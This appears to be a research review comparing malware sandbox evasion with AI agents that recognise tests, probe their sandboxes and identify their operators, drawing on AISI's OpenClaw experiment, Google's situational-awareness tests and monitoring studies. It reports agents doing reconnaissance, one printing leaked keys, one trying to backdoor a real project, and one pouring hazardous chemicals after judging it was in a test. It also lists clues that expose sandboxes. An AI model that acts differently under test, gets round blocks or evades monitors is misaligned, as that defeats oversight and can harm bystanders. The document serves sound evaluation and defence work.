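A program may check its environment for reasons other than evasion, such as opening a menu next to the cursor or dividing work among processors. To find out which checks were attempts at evasion, the researchers selected 10,000 samples and ran each twice, changing the result of one check between runs. The four most common checks read the time since the computer started, the hypervisor bit, the mouse position and the number of processors. Changing their results made no difference to the program's behavior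 in about 92% of cases, but changing the results of three checks for debuggers altered it in 96% of cases.

The researchers therefore left the four common checks out of their results. The table gives the percentage of programs that used at least one of the remaining techniques, counting only programs that started successfully.

| Programs | Number that started | Used at least one technique |
|---|---|---|
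| Malware first analyzed in 2016 | 17,094 | 32.0% |
| Malware first analyzed in 2017 | 18,367 | 32.0% |
| Malware first analyzed in 2018 | 18,852 | 29.8% |
| Malware first analyzed in 2019 | 17,173 | 35.8% |
| Malware first analyzed in 2020 | 18,306 | 40.4% |
| Malware from 697 families, December 2020 to January 2021 | 59,468 | 42.1% |
| Malware from targeted attacks | 3,601 | 29.6% |
| Harmless programs | 4,905 | 8.4% |

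Evasion was common but far from universal, and evasive programs typically used only one technique. Malware from targeted attacks was less evasive than ordinary malware from 2020, although one might expect it to be the most evasive. Only 33 of the 697 families used evasion in every sample, so analysts could often learn about an evasive program by studying a non-evasive one from the same family.

The percentages could be too low, because the tool recognised only known techniques and the researchers excluded the hypervisor bit, which some malware uses for evasion. They could also be too high, since 8.4% of harmless programs used the same techniques. The samples end in January 2021, so they can't show how common evasion is in current malware.

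### What a virtual machine is worth as a clue

Checks for virtual machines declined even as evasion in general became more common. By the end of the period, about 20% of evasive samples checked for virtual machines, compared with about 80% that looked for debuggers. In 2016 and 2017, the most common technique was checking whether the network adapter's address belonged to VirtualBox, a popular virtual machine program. By 2020, that check was no longer in the top 20.

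Garfinkel and colleagues predicted this decline in 2007. They expected companies to move their servers onto virtual machines. Malware that avoided virtual machines would then miss many commercial, military and institutional targets, and malware that shut itself down in them would give companies another reason to use them. Maffia and colleagues offer the same explanation for the decline they measured.

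Running in a virtual machine became weaker evidence of an analysis sandbox as more of the computers attackers wanted to infect became virtual. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of sandboxes are virtual machines but only 1% of an attacker's targets are. Virtual machines are then 95 times as common among sandboxes as among targets. If the share among targets rises to 50% and nothing else changes, this likelihood ratio falls to 1.9, even though the malware detects virtual machines as accurately as before.

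The incentive to stop avoiding virtual machines depends on the target. An attacker who wants to lock a company's servers for ransom would lose too many targets by avoiding them, while one who steals passwords from home computers would lose fewer. This explanation is untested, because the researchers measured which checks the malware ran, not why its developers chose them. Some developers may have switched to checking the hypervisor bit, which the published trend excludes.

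### Traces of AI tools

In July 2026, Sui and colleagues proposed a fourth generation of checks, which look for traces of AI software. This software leaves folders, settings and packages that remain after people stop using it, and analysis sandbox operators have had little reason to install it. The researchers wrote *probes*, small Windows programs that reported which traces were present and needed no administrator rights.

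They collected the traces automatically from the documentation and configuration files of AI projects on GitHub. The traces are folders, environment variables, network ports and, most often, Python packages. The abstract attributes 450 traces to 284 projects, but in the tables all 450 come from only 41 projects that were popular at the time. A separate list of 4,150 checks came from a larger group of 253 projects.

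In February 2026, the researchers submitted the probes to seven analysis services and ran them once on each of three real computers. The total number of traces hardly separated the two groups. Of the 450 traces on the list, the services had at most 1.3% (about six), while the real computers had 1.8% (about eight), 3.3% and 10.0%.

The twelve traces that none of the services had were much better clues. Nine were folders:

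- four belonging to the coding tools Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI
- two belonging to Hugging Face and Ollama, which people use to download and run models
- two belonging to Anaconda and Jupyter, which are popular with Python programmers
- one belonging to CUDA, Nvidia's software for calculating on graphics cards

The others were a variable for an OpenAI access key and two network ports, used by Ollama and Jupyter.

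The evidence for these twelve traces is thin. The researchers chose the three computers because they had AI tools, so this sample can't show how common the traces are on ordinary computers. The researchers call this a proof of concept. They also picked the twelve after seeing the results. With hundreds of candidates and only three real computers, some traces could separate the groups by chance, and only a test on new computers would show which ones still work. The researchers don't claim that any malware uses these checks yet.

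The researchers started with a clean Windows 11 computer and repeated the probes through 214 installation steps to establish that AI software caused the traces. The share of traces on the larger list that were present rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the share of traditional virtual machine checks that gave a positive result stayed between 5.1% and 5.5%.

This is good evidence of the cause, but it exaggerates how much the traces would help malware. The first ten steps, which covered the well-known tools, raised the share to only 3.9%. Most of the remaining rise came from 199 automatic attempts to install Python packages, about half of which succeeded the first time. Python packages made up 719 of the 735 final traces, and they were the least useful kind for telling real computers from analysis services, because some services have them too.

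The researchers then faked the traces on a clean computer. When they faked every missing trace, the share on the larger list reached 39.6%, more than twice the share the real software had produced. That many traces would itself be suspicious. When they faked only eight of the twelve best clues, the share on the list of 450 was 1.8%, the same as on the real computer with the fewest traces. But simple checks could still expose most of the fakes.

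Sui and colleagues conclude that imitating the tools convincingly takes defenders much more effort than checking for them takes malware authors. That follows for fakes, but an operator could install a few of the tools properly, as the researchers did, and would then mainly have to keep them up to date.

### Running the same sample in several environments

All these defenses require an operator to know or guess what the malware checks. The strongest general method, which doesn't require this, is to run the same program in several environments, such as an emulator, a virtual machine and a physical computer, and compare what it does. If it encrypts files on the physical computer but exits in the virtual machine, it is probably reacting to some difference between them, even if nobody knows which one. Researchers have also used such comparisons to discover new checks, because a change in behavior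 between two nearly identical environments points to the feature that caused it. Maffia and colleagues acknowledge that this method is better at detecting evasion in general than their own tool, which looks only for known techniques.

Labrèche and colleagues studied *downloaders*, programs that infect a computer and then fetch other malware, often for criminals who have paid for access. Over 12 months, they ran downloaders 151,189 times on virtual machines that differed in apparent country, Windows version, display language, keyboard layout, browsing history and cookies. Some malware families more often infected machines with particular browser profiles, keyboard layouts or Windows versions. One family infected machines less often when they had a certain keyboard layout.

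The researchers didn't have to read the code of thousands of samples. The code might not have explained the samples' behavior anyway, because a downloader can send a description of the machine to the criminals' server, which then selects what to install. The results also show that malware can react to its environment for reasons other than avoiding analysts. For example, a criminal who wants victims in one country has reason to check the keyboard layout.

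A comparison works only if at least one environment passes the malware's checks for a victim's machine. If every environment shares the same sign of analysis, the malware may behave harmlessly in all of them, and analysts will see no difference. Differences can also have unrelated causes, such as an attacker's server being offline during one run. Labrèche and colleagues reduced this problem by running different profiles at the same time and looking for patterns over many runs, but each additional environment or run takes up machines that could be analyzing other samples.

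Afianian and colleagues recommend more work on *path exploration*, in which analysts find the points where a program can take different actions and examine each one. This doesn't require an environment that deceives the malware, and they believe it could defeat every kind of evasion, including waiting. It is less helpful when a criminal's server determines the action, because the program doesn't contain the malware that the server would have sent.

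## How far agents resemble evasive malware

In March 2026, the security researchers Aonzo, Francillon, Sahin and Perito applied the lessons of malware analysis to AI agents. They argue in *Evasive Intelligence* that an agent might recognise a test and behave differently in it, so that its results look better than its behavior in deployment. They consider this plausible under three conditions:

- the agent works over many steps
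- it can probe its environment with tools and interpret what it finds
- pressure from selection or deployment makes it useful for the agent to appear safe

Aonzo and colleagues count an agent's different behavior in a test as evasion if it makes the test unrepresentative, whatever the cause. A model might behave differently because of its training, the wording of its prompt or badly chosen rewards, so an agent can be evasive without being malicious or even having a stable goal.

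They also limit the comparison, writing, "We do not claim that agents are malware." They see the resemblance in the testing, where an agent and a malware sample can both observe the tester's equipment. They describe the evidence as preliminary and mostly from controlled experiments. In one of their examples, researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave when the prompt gave a certain year, and the behavior survived standard safety training. This shows that a model can behave this way, but not that models learn to do so by themselves.

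### How well the conditions hold

An agent that runs in a loop takes many steps, so a fact it reads early can influence everything it does afterwards. Errors give it more opportunities to learn such facts by adding steps. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) simulated errors such as missing files and found that tasks took two to three times as many steps.

There is also good evidence that agents can interpret what they find. Early runs for *Is this machine playing?* (2026), in which agents act in a simulated world, used no sandbox. Some agents inferred from the surrounding folders that they were the subjects of an experiment and began writing notes about what the researchers were testing.

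*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. The agents noticed that equipment readings were zero, that timestamps counted from zero and that the crew had placeholder names. After the researchers corrected these details, the agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports. The researchers caution that the agents may still not have believed it was real.

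The pressure to appear safe is harder to establish. A developer may retrain or withhold a model that fails safety tests, so appearing safe helps a model get released. But a model that behaves safely everywhere passes too, so evasion is useful only if something also favors behavior that testers would reject. Malware meets this requirement because its author wrote it to do harm.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 23 models did things that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the AI down. Across 11 scenarios, it varied six strategic factors, which should matter to a model pursuing its own advantage, and six others. The strategic factors included whether a person would apparently review the model's actions, and the others included the date and general instructions about how to behave.

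The strategic factors explained about as much of the differences as the other group of factors did. They should have explained most of the differences if models behaved well mainly to avoid consequences. Human review was not among the four factors with the largest effects, and the strategic factors didn't become more important as models became more capable.

These results are evidence against a strong general tendency to behave well only under supervision, but they don't rule it out. The first versions of the scenarios typically produced no disapproved behavior, so Järviniemi and colleagues changed them until some appeared. The scenarios also told the models about human review, whereas an agent with a shell might have to find signs of it on its own.

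By contrast, one model tested in *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, behaved more safely in episodes where it suspected a test. It acted unsafely in 24% of those episodes and 39% of the others, although the suspicion may not have caused the difference.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Malware runs checks that its author chose in advance, so an operator can test a sandbox against known checks and fix whatever fails. No list can cover everything that a language model might flag as odd. A malware author would have no reason to check for placeholder crew names, but an agent can notice them because it has learned what names normally look like. However, malware runs its checks every time, while an agent may never look for a clue, or may read one and ignore it.

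The purpose of a check is also clearer in malware, whose author usually profits from evading analysis. An agent chooses its commands as it works and may have no aim beyond the task. Even in malware, a check doesn't prove evasion, as Maffia and colleagues found by changing the results of common checks. Researchers could do the same with agents by changing one clue at a time, but they would need many runs, because an agent's behavior varies even when its environment stays the same.

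Agents also often write down why they are running a command. The stated reason may be incomplete, but malware analysts have nothing comparable.

The largest difference is that agents need facts about their environment to do their work. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex access to cloud systems and a question about them, but no inventory, so the agents had to list the systems' contents themselves. In *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026), an agent studied environments before it knew what its tasks would be. It listed files and apps before opening them, and tried out tools to see how they responded. One version tried out tools in 84 of 93 cases on one benchmark.

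Some developers add probing on purpose. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) describes a method for choosing when an agent should check its beliefs about its surroundings. On spatial tasks, 73.5% of the checks chosen this way corrected a mistaken belief, compared with 55% of checks made at random. An operator who blocked probing would therefore also stop agents from correcting some of their mistakes.

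### Orientation and reconnaissance

An agent can inspect its environment to learn what the task requires (*orientation*) or to learn who runs or watches it (*reconnaissance*). The two differ in purpose, so the same command can serve either.

| What the agent reads | Orientation | Reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Find the address of the project's database | Find the name of the platform or operator |
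| List of running processes | See whether a server has started | Look for programs that monitor the agent |
| DNS settings | Find out why a short name doesn't work | Identify the organisation that owns the network |
| Commit history | Find the change that caused a fault | Find out who works on the project |
| Date and time | Explain an expired certificate | Judge whether somebody has staged the task |

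An experiment with coding agents shows how hard it can be to tell them apart from evasive malware. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents small programming projects, some of which included a practice service with forbidden functions. In many runs, a filter blocked and recorded forbidden requests.

In three runs, the agent OpenCode, using a DeepSeek model, listed the processes in its container without being told to. Two of the lists included the command that ran the whole experiment. That command listed all the experimental conditions and showed that a gate was on, but not which condition applied to the current run. The third list included the gate itself.

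OpenCode made the third list after the gate had refused its first requests. This could easily be orientation, since a programmer might do the same to find out why a service wasn't working. It could also be an attempt to find out what was blocking the agent, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

An agent's reason for inspecting its environment hardly affects whether a test is valid. An agent that finds the name of an experiment while looking for a broken server has the same information as one that searched for the name. Testers who want to know whether a result is reliable should therefore check what the agent read. The agent's purpose matters when they want to know whether it tends to investigate its operator.

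The agent's next steps can help show its purpose. If it lists its environment variables and then uses one to connect to a database, it was probably orienting itself. Orientation is a much weaker explanation if the agent has already finished the task and then looks up who owns the network.

The model may not have chosen to probe. Many agents can load *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts written by other people. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how a script in a skill can read the agent's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and send them to an attacker. An operator would see a process started by the agent collecting information about its machine. In this case the agent would be running actual malware, but the purpose would be the attacker's.

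### Probing with and without a request

When researchers ask an agent to probe its environment, the results show what it can find and whether it will cooperate, but not how often it would probe without being asked. AISI's experiment was of this kind, because the researchers told the agent to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that operates a computer, and five products based on it. Each agent received 205 instructions that an attacker might use, 29 of which concerned *discovery*, meaning the exploration of a system and its network. Tencent's QClaw carried out the most discovery instructions, 24 of the 29, and MiniMax's MaxClaw carried out the fewest, 14.

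Wang and colleagues explain that agents often take discovery instructions for ordinary diagnosis. Administrators also list network connections and processes, so an agent that refused would be less useful to them. A model that refuses to steal credentials may still explore the machine. With GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw carried out 16 discovery instructions but refused all 14 instructions to obtain passwords and other credentials. With Kimi-K2.5, it carried out 14 discovery instructions and four of the credential ones.

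Agents also probe without being asked, especially when something goes wrong. Jha and colleagues gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and simulated ordinary errors. They called it *local reconnaissance* when an agent searched unrelated parts of the machine, and *web reconnaissance* when it searched unrelated parts of the web. The table shows the cases of at least medium severity for GPT-5 in four harnesses.

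| Harness | Local reconnaissance in 72 runs with errors on the machine | Web reconnaissance in 120 runs with a missing web page |
|---|---|---|
| Claw Code | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 7 | 18 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 25 | 83 |
| Magentic-One | 10 | 49 |

The rate therefore depends heavily on the harness, even with the same model. It also depends on whether the agent encounters an error. In 406 successful runs without simulated errors, the researchers found only three cases of unsafe behavior across all 13 kinds they looked for, and none was severe. Both kinds of reconnaissance became more common with each newer OpenAI model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, although the researchers ran most of these models far fewer times than GPT-5.

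Most of this behavior is better described as orientation that went too far. The agents were typically looking for a missing file or another way to finish the task, not for their operator, but they could still learn about the experiment. In one run, Claude Code couldn't find a web page, so it examined its proxy settings and tried other sites until it worked out that the network was treating one domain differently. The researchers had used a proxy to simulate the missing page, so the agent had detected part of the experimental setup. It saved its findings in the project's memory, where later agents could read them.

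Dhuri found three process lists in 807 recorded steps, but unrequested probing may have been more common than that. He found the lists only because he was searching the records for the names of hidden test files, so he would have missed any list that didn't include those names. In another run, OpenCode printed its environment variables, including access keys for four AI companies, which Dhuri's harness had left there by mistake.

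Neither experiment measured how often agents try, without being asked, to find out who is running them. An operator would need that figure to judge how closely agents resemble evasive malware in practice.

### Probing as a warning sign

Aonzo and colleagues advise operators to treat probing as a risk signal. The signal is less useful when reconnaissance is rare. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 10,000 sessions involve reconnaissance, and a rule catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the rest. The rule would flag 9 sessions that involve reconnaissance and about 500 that don't.

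| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other sessions | About 500 | About 9,490 | 9,990 |

About 98% of the flags are false alarms. A flag is 18 times as likely in a reconnaissance session as in another session, but the odds of reconnaissance are only about 1 to 1,000 before a flag and about 1 to 55 after one.

People may not have time to check so many sessions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people could review only 2% of an agent's runs. In the invented example, 2% would be 200 sessions. Reviewers who picked 200 of the flagged sessions at random would find three or four of the ten reconnaissance sessions on average.

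The rule could still look excellent in a benchmark. If half of the benchmark's sessions involved reconnaissance, 95% of its flags would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* warns about this problem, which arises because benchmarks contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic.

Existing monitors produce many false alarms even on test data. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined monitors that look for unsafe behavior in general and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of their alarms were for safe runs. If unsafe runs were rarer in deployment and the monitors otherwise worked equally well, a larger share of alarms would be false.

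The invented rate of 5% may also be too low for a rule about probing, since so much ordinary work begins with probing. Searching an agent's text for suspicious words can also flag ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a broad search of 1,680 runs for signs that models suspected a test, using words such as "simulation" and "monitoring". Most of the matches were ordinary descriptions of the task, which involved simulated services.

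Security software already confuses agents with intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines a week of alerts from customers' Windows computers. In one case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows tool that intruders often misuse. When the security software blocked the attempt, Codex tried a second such tool. Switching methods like this used to suggest a human attacker, but harmless agents now do it routinely. Sophos doesn't give the total number of computers or agent sessions, so its figures don't show how often this happens.

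The company still wants to keep some of the rules because certain actions, such as decrypting the passwords saved in a browser, are risky whoever performs them. An alarm for decrypting passwords can justify blocking the action at once. Listing processes does little harm by itself, and the concern is mainly why the agent did it, so an alarm for it justifies little more than an automatic check of what the agent did next.

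Aonzo and colleagues also recommend *least privilege*, giving an agent only the access it needs. This does not depend on judging the agent's purpose. If Dhuri's harness had not left other companies' keys in the environment, OpenCode could not have printed them, whatever its reason for listing the variables.

They also recommend running the same tasks in several harnesses and reporting the worst result. Like malware analysts' comparisons between machines, this can reveal unsafe behavior that appears in only one environment, but it doesn't show why. GPT-5's web reconnaissance ranged from 0 to 83 cases in 120 runs depending on the harness, and that difference could arise even if the model never suspected a test.

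## Identifying the provider, the organisation and the purpose

An agent trying to find out who is running it, and why, has to distinguish between several parties. Suppose an accountant at a shipping company asks a coding agent to repair a program that prints invoices. One company owns the hardware, another provides the sandbox, another developed the model, and the shipping company pays for all of it. The accountant's purpose may not appear anywhere on the machine. She might need to send invoices today, or she might be trying out the agent before her company buys it.

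*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on using public information to detect AI agents that people have lost control of, distinguishes an organisation that runs an agent in the cloud from the cloud provider and the model provider. The model provider logs requests to the model, while the organisation logs what the agent's tools do.

### Which clues answer which question

| Question | Typical clues | What the agent must already know |
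|---|---|---|
| Which cloud provider owns the hardware? | Firmware names, kernel version, outgoing address | Which company uses these names |
| Which platform provides the sandbox? | Platform variables, issuer of a proxy's certificates | Which products use these labels |
| Who developed the model? | The prompt, the harness's settings | Which company makes the named model |
| Which organisation operates the agent? | Internal domain names, package mirrors, permitted destinations | Who owns the domain or uses those services |
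| Which person started the run? | Usernames, file paths, commit authors | Who works there and how they form usernames |
| What is the run for? | The task, the data, project names | What the organisation does, and how its tests differ from its other work |

Cloud providers and sandbox platforms are usually the easiest to identify, because they label their machines on purpose and publish documentation that may be in a model's training data. For example, an agent that finds "Amazon EC2" in the firmware table can identify the provider with little inference.

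The machine may hold less evidence of the model's developer, because the model usually runs elsewhere. A harness that works with many models normally has the model's name in its settings, but an operator can enter a neutral name and the address of its own proxy. The model then has only its prompt and training as evidence of who developed it.

An organisation's name usually appears in a sandbox because a server or package mirror needs an address, and rarely because the organisation wanted to identify itself to the code inside. The agent can identify the organisation only if it knows whose address it is. A model would probably recognise a famous laboratory's domain but might not recognise a small company's initials.

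Usernames are even more ambiguous. An account called `jokafor` could belong to any employee with that initial and surname. Even if the agent finds the right person, that person may have set up the project years ago, and a colleague or a scheduled job may have started this run.

Researchers who study websites from outside face a similar problem. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examined which sites had adopted encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and whether the site's owner or its hosting company was responsible. The researchers first identified the hosting company, mostly by comparing addresses and DNS records with known patterns. They then estimated who managed the encryption settings. They took many sites sharing one address as a sign that the hosting company did, and a dedicated address with a certificate matching the site's own domain as a sign that the owner did. They labelled these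 sites "potentially" managed by the hosting company or the owner, and classified the rest as unknown.

An agent should be at least as cautious about identifying a person or a purpose, because each conclusion depends on earlier ones. Suppose it is 95% sure which organisation owns a domain, 80% sure which employee a username belongs to if the organisation is right, and 70% sure that this employee is running a test if both earlier conclusions are right. The chance that all three conclusions are correct is only 53%.

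Purpose is especially difficult to identify because software can normally run without it, so the environment often has no label for it. Knowing the organisation helps, but one organisation can have several purposes. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which the institute used models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. An agent in that exercise could have correctly identified AISI and concluded that it was being tested, but it would have been wrong to assume that the systems were imitations.

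A model can also recognise that its environment is staged but misjudge why. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes described a test of its behaviour as contrived, but took it for a puzzle that called for unconventional solutions or a simulation without consequences. This reasoning sometimes made the model more likely to do what the testers didn't want.

### The OpenClaw experiment

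AISI tested how many of these questions an agent could answer from inside one of its sandboxes, and published the results on 20 April 2026. The agent was OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger launched in 2025 under the name Clawdbot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. People normally run it on their own computers as a personal assistant and choose which company's language model it uses. AISI's blog post doesn't name the model used in this experiment.

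OpenClaw's central program, the *gateway*, runs on the same machine that the agent operates. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains that when a user sends a message, the gateway collects the chat history, the agent's skills and its permitted tools, and passes them to the model.

OpenClaw ran inside the sandbox and could read its own settings, which differs from AISI's usual arrangement. AISI's own testing software, Inspect, stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, as the institute describes elsewhere. An agent under Inspect can explore the sandbox but doesn't normally find the harness's settings there.

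AISI initially blocked all of OpenClaw's outside network access, leaving only internal proxies to language models. The researchers then told the agent to use its tools to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. It made five main discoveries.

**The organisation.** The agent identified AISI by name from domain names in the network settings and certificates.

The agent inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's DNS settings. AISI describes this person as the operator, so the agent identified the right person in this case.

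**The cloud provider.** Hardware identifiers and version strings revealed which company's cloud AISI was using, and which specific hardware.

The agent worked out from its configuration files how AISI routes requests to language models through an internal proxy and how the proxy checks that they are authorised. This discovery depended most on the choice of harness, since the files belonged to OpenClaw.

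One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular purpose). The agent used the names to reconstruct an accurate chronology of AISI's research themes.

A list of model names can reveal more than any single name. If a laboratory puts a topic and a date in each model's name, one name shows that somebody worked on that topic, but an agent that sees a thousand can work out when the laboratory took up each topic, how much work it did and when it moved on. The list may also include projects by colleagues who had nothing to do with the agent's task, even though the operator never meant to show the agent their work.

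AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round of prompting, but the agent repeatedly found facts in one place that the researchers had hidden in another. This is unsurprising for an organisation's name, because many programs need it for different reasons. AISI describes the techniques and its countermeasures in a separate technical paper.

### How much the experiment proves

The experiment shows that an agent can identify its operator from inside a sandbox with a restricted network. AISI knew the correct answers and could check the agent's inferences against them, so the experiment is better evidence than a transcript in which an agent only claims to know who is running it.

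AISI's finding doesn't show unprompted probing, because researchers asked the agent to find out why it had been deployed. AISI says the agent concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation from the nature of its deployment and its knowledge of the institute's work. The request may also have been a clue, since customers seldom ask an agent this but a researcher studying the question would.

The blog post also doesn't report a success rate, the number of runs, or whether the agent made wrong guesses as well as correct ones. An agent that names only the right organisation is much more impressive than one that names ten, including the right one. Wang and colleagues did count successes for OpenClaw and related products, but they measured whether the agents carried out instructions to explore a machine, not whether they identified its operator.

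The later rounds are hard to interpret without knowing what the agent remembered. If the researchers kept the chat history between rounds, the agent already knew it was looking for AISI and only had to confirm the name. If they cleared the history each time, the result is stronger, because recovering a name from scratch in a hardened sandbox is harder than confirming one.

AISI may be easier to recognise than most operators. Its name includes its field, its work is public, and it probably appears in language models' training data. At a small engineering firm, the same agent might find a domain name that identifies the firm just as clearly, yet learn nothing about the firm's purpose. Repeating the experiment at several organisations would show how much the result depended on AISI's prominence. Giving the agent an ordinary programming task on the same platform would show how many of the facts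 it finds without looking for them.

### Google's tests of situational awareness

Google tests its own models for a related ability, *situational awareness*, which it defined in November 2025 as the ability to work out and use relevant details of a model's deployment setting. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results for 11 tests that Phuong and colleagues introduced earlier that year.

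The tests measure whether a model can reason about itself as an agent in a particular setting and act on what it learns. Many require it to realise that it can gain abilities it doesn't have at the start. In one, "Max Tokens", the agent's settings severely limit how much text it can produce at a time, but its task requires longer answers. It can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own settings.

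Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 challenges. Google gave it 50 attempts and a harness that prompted it to reason and reflect on its progress. It performed broadly like the earlier Gemini 2.5 models, with notable gains on two challenges, "read logs" and "approved directories". The tests used a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google expected to perform much like the released one.

These results and the OpenClaw experiment measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. OpenClaw had to find and recognise names, which suits a model trained on a lot of text, and didn't have to change anything. The agent in "Max Tokens" had to understand how its settings affected it, but it could solve its problem without knowing which company or person had written them. The model and harness were also different, so the two results can't show which skill is generally harder.

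Phuong and colleagues argue that a model would need at least basic situational awareness, together with the stealth of a highly skilled human, to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Google therefore tests for both, separately. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth challenges, and Google concluded that the model lacked the abilities it would need to seriously undermine human control.

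According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, Google publishes its full results in safety reports and summarises them in *model cards*, short documents that accompany its models. The card for a newer model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, appeared in February 2026. According to the blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in the misalignment part of its assessment, but gave no details and judged the model too inconsistent to reach the relevant level.

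Google later reclassified that level. In 2025, it was a "Critical Capability Level", which marks a risk of severe harm, although Google called its work on misalignment exploratory. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which took effect in April, makes stealth and situational awareness a "Tracked Capability Level", a lower threshold at which risks from misalignment may begin. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. If that risk is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

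### When the facts leave the sandbox

An agent that learns its operator's name could then disclose it to outsiders. This is more likely when the agent has access to outside services, which many of AISI's evaluations require. AISI warns that agents could include sensitive facts in their requests because of their own reasoning or because of a *prompt injection*, an instruction someone has hidden in material the agent reads.

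An agent can reveal identifying details to a third party by accident. Suppose a package fails to install and the agent searches the web for the full error message. The message contains the name of an internal server and a file path with an employee's username. The search company now has both, and the agent's operator can't delete them from the search company's records.

The company that provides the model often has such facts already, because the harness sends it the output of the agent's commands. *Signals in the Noise* notes that some providers let business customers turn off logging of requests and answers, and delete stored records. An operator can negotiate those terms in advance, but it usually won't have such an agreement with every website an agent might visit.

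A leaked name may harm the employee even if it doesn't harm the organisation. Someone who knows her name, her employer and her current project can write her a convincing fraudulent message. She may not have known that the sandbox contained her name, and someone else may have started the run.

The damage to the organisation depends on which facts leak. The name of its cloud provider is rarely secret. A description of how an internal proxy authorises requests is more useful to an attacker, and a chronology of research can reveal unpublished work. *Signals in the Noise* explains that, unless there is a leak, outsiders normally struggle to trace a cloud agent's activity because the evidence is spread over many servers. A request containing the organisation's name and a few internal details could be the leak that lets outsiders connect that evidence.

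Passwords and access keys are more immediately dangerous than names. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly warned that some OpenClaw users had exposed the agent's control page to the internet (Krebs on Security, 2026). An outsider could use the page to read the agent's configuration file, including its credentials, and then impersonate the operator to the operator's contacts. However, the operator can replace a stolen key, while an employee can't easily change her name and an organisation can't change its past research.

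Leaked facts can also affect later tests. If an agent posts an evaluation body's internal domain names on a public page, later models may be trained on that page, and later agents may find it in a search. They could then use the names to identify a test machine.

Wrong conclusions can harm people unconnected with the operator. In July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber test with open internet access. It found that some agents had directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

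One of those agents, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had searched the internet for anything related to its exercise. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent found a code repository whose name matched a keyword from the exercise. This led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's DNS cache, a temporary record of addresses the machine has looked up. Neither developer was connected to AISI or the test.

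A search of the whole internet makes such coincidences likely. If there are 100 million public repositories and one in a million has the keyword in its name, about 100 will match by chance. Even if one more belongs to the exercise, a matching repository picked at random has about a 1% chance of being the right one. The cache entry may have added little. It shows only that some program on the machine looked up the domain, and an agent that has been browsing for hours may have made that lookup itself.

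The agent took the two matches as evidence of a connection and tried to get malicious code into one developer's project. The maintainer rejected the code after a bystander publicly warned that it was malicious, and AISI says it has found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

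## Being in a sandbox and being tested

An agent may make four judgements about its situation: that it is in a virtual machine, that it is in a sandbox, that it is being tested, and that the test measures some particular thing. None of these judgements implies the next.

| True judgement | Example in which the next judgement would be false |
|---|---|
| I am in a virtual machine | An agent repairs a shop's website on a rented virtual machine. It has administrator rights and an open network, so it isn't in a sandbox. |
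| I am in a sandbox | A customer's coding agent works in a disposable container, and the customer uses the result. It isn't in a test. |
| I am in a test | A model realises that its task is a test but thinks the test rewards obedience, when it measures whether the model will refuse. |

The last example comes from *SayDo*, the benchmark for models that control robots. In one task, an operator asks the robot to mix a buffer solution from two bottles, which contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Mixing them releases chlorine gas, so the safe response is to decline. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and considered that it might be supposed to refuse. It then wrongly decided that pouring was probably the expected behavior, and it poured.

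A model can also be tested without a sandbox, for example with a single chat question that gives it no machine to inspect. Nor does a sandbox require a virtual machine, since it can be a container on a physical Linux computer.

Evaluation awareness concerns only the last two judgements. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes the stages of recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A model can recognise a test without saying so, or mention the possibility and then ignore it. Each way of measuring awareness captures only some of these stages.

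### Asking the model

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* does this with up to five questions per model, chosen from a list of 20. The transcript's score is the share of answers in which the model says it comes from a test.

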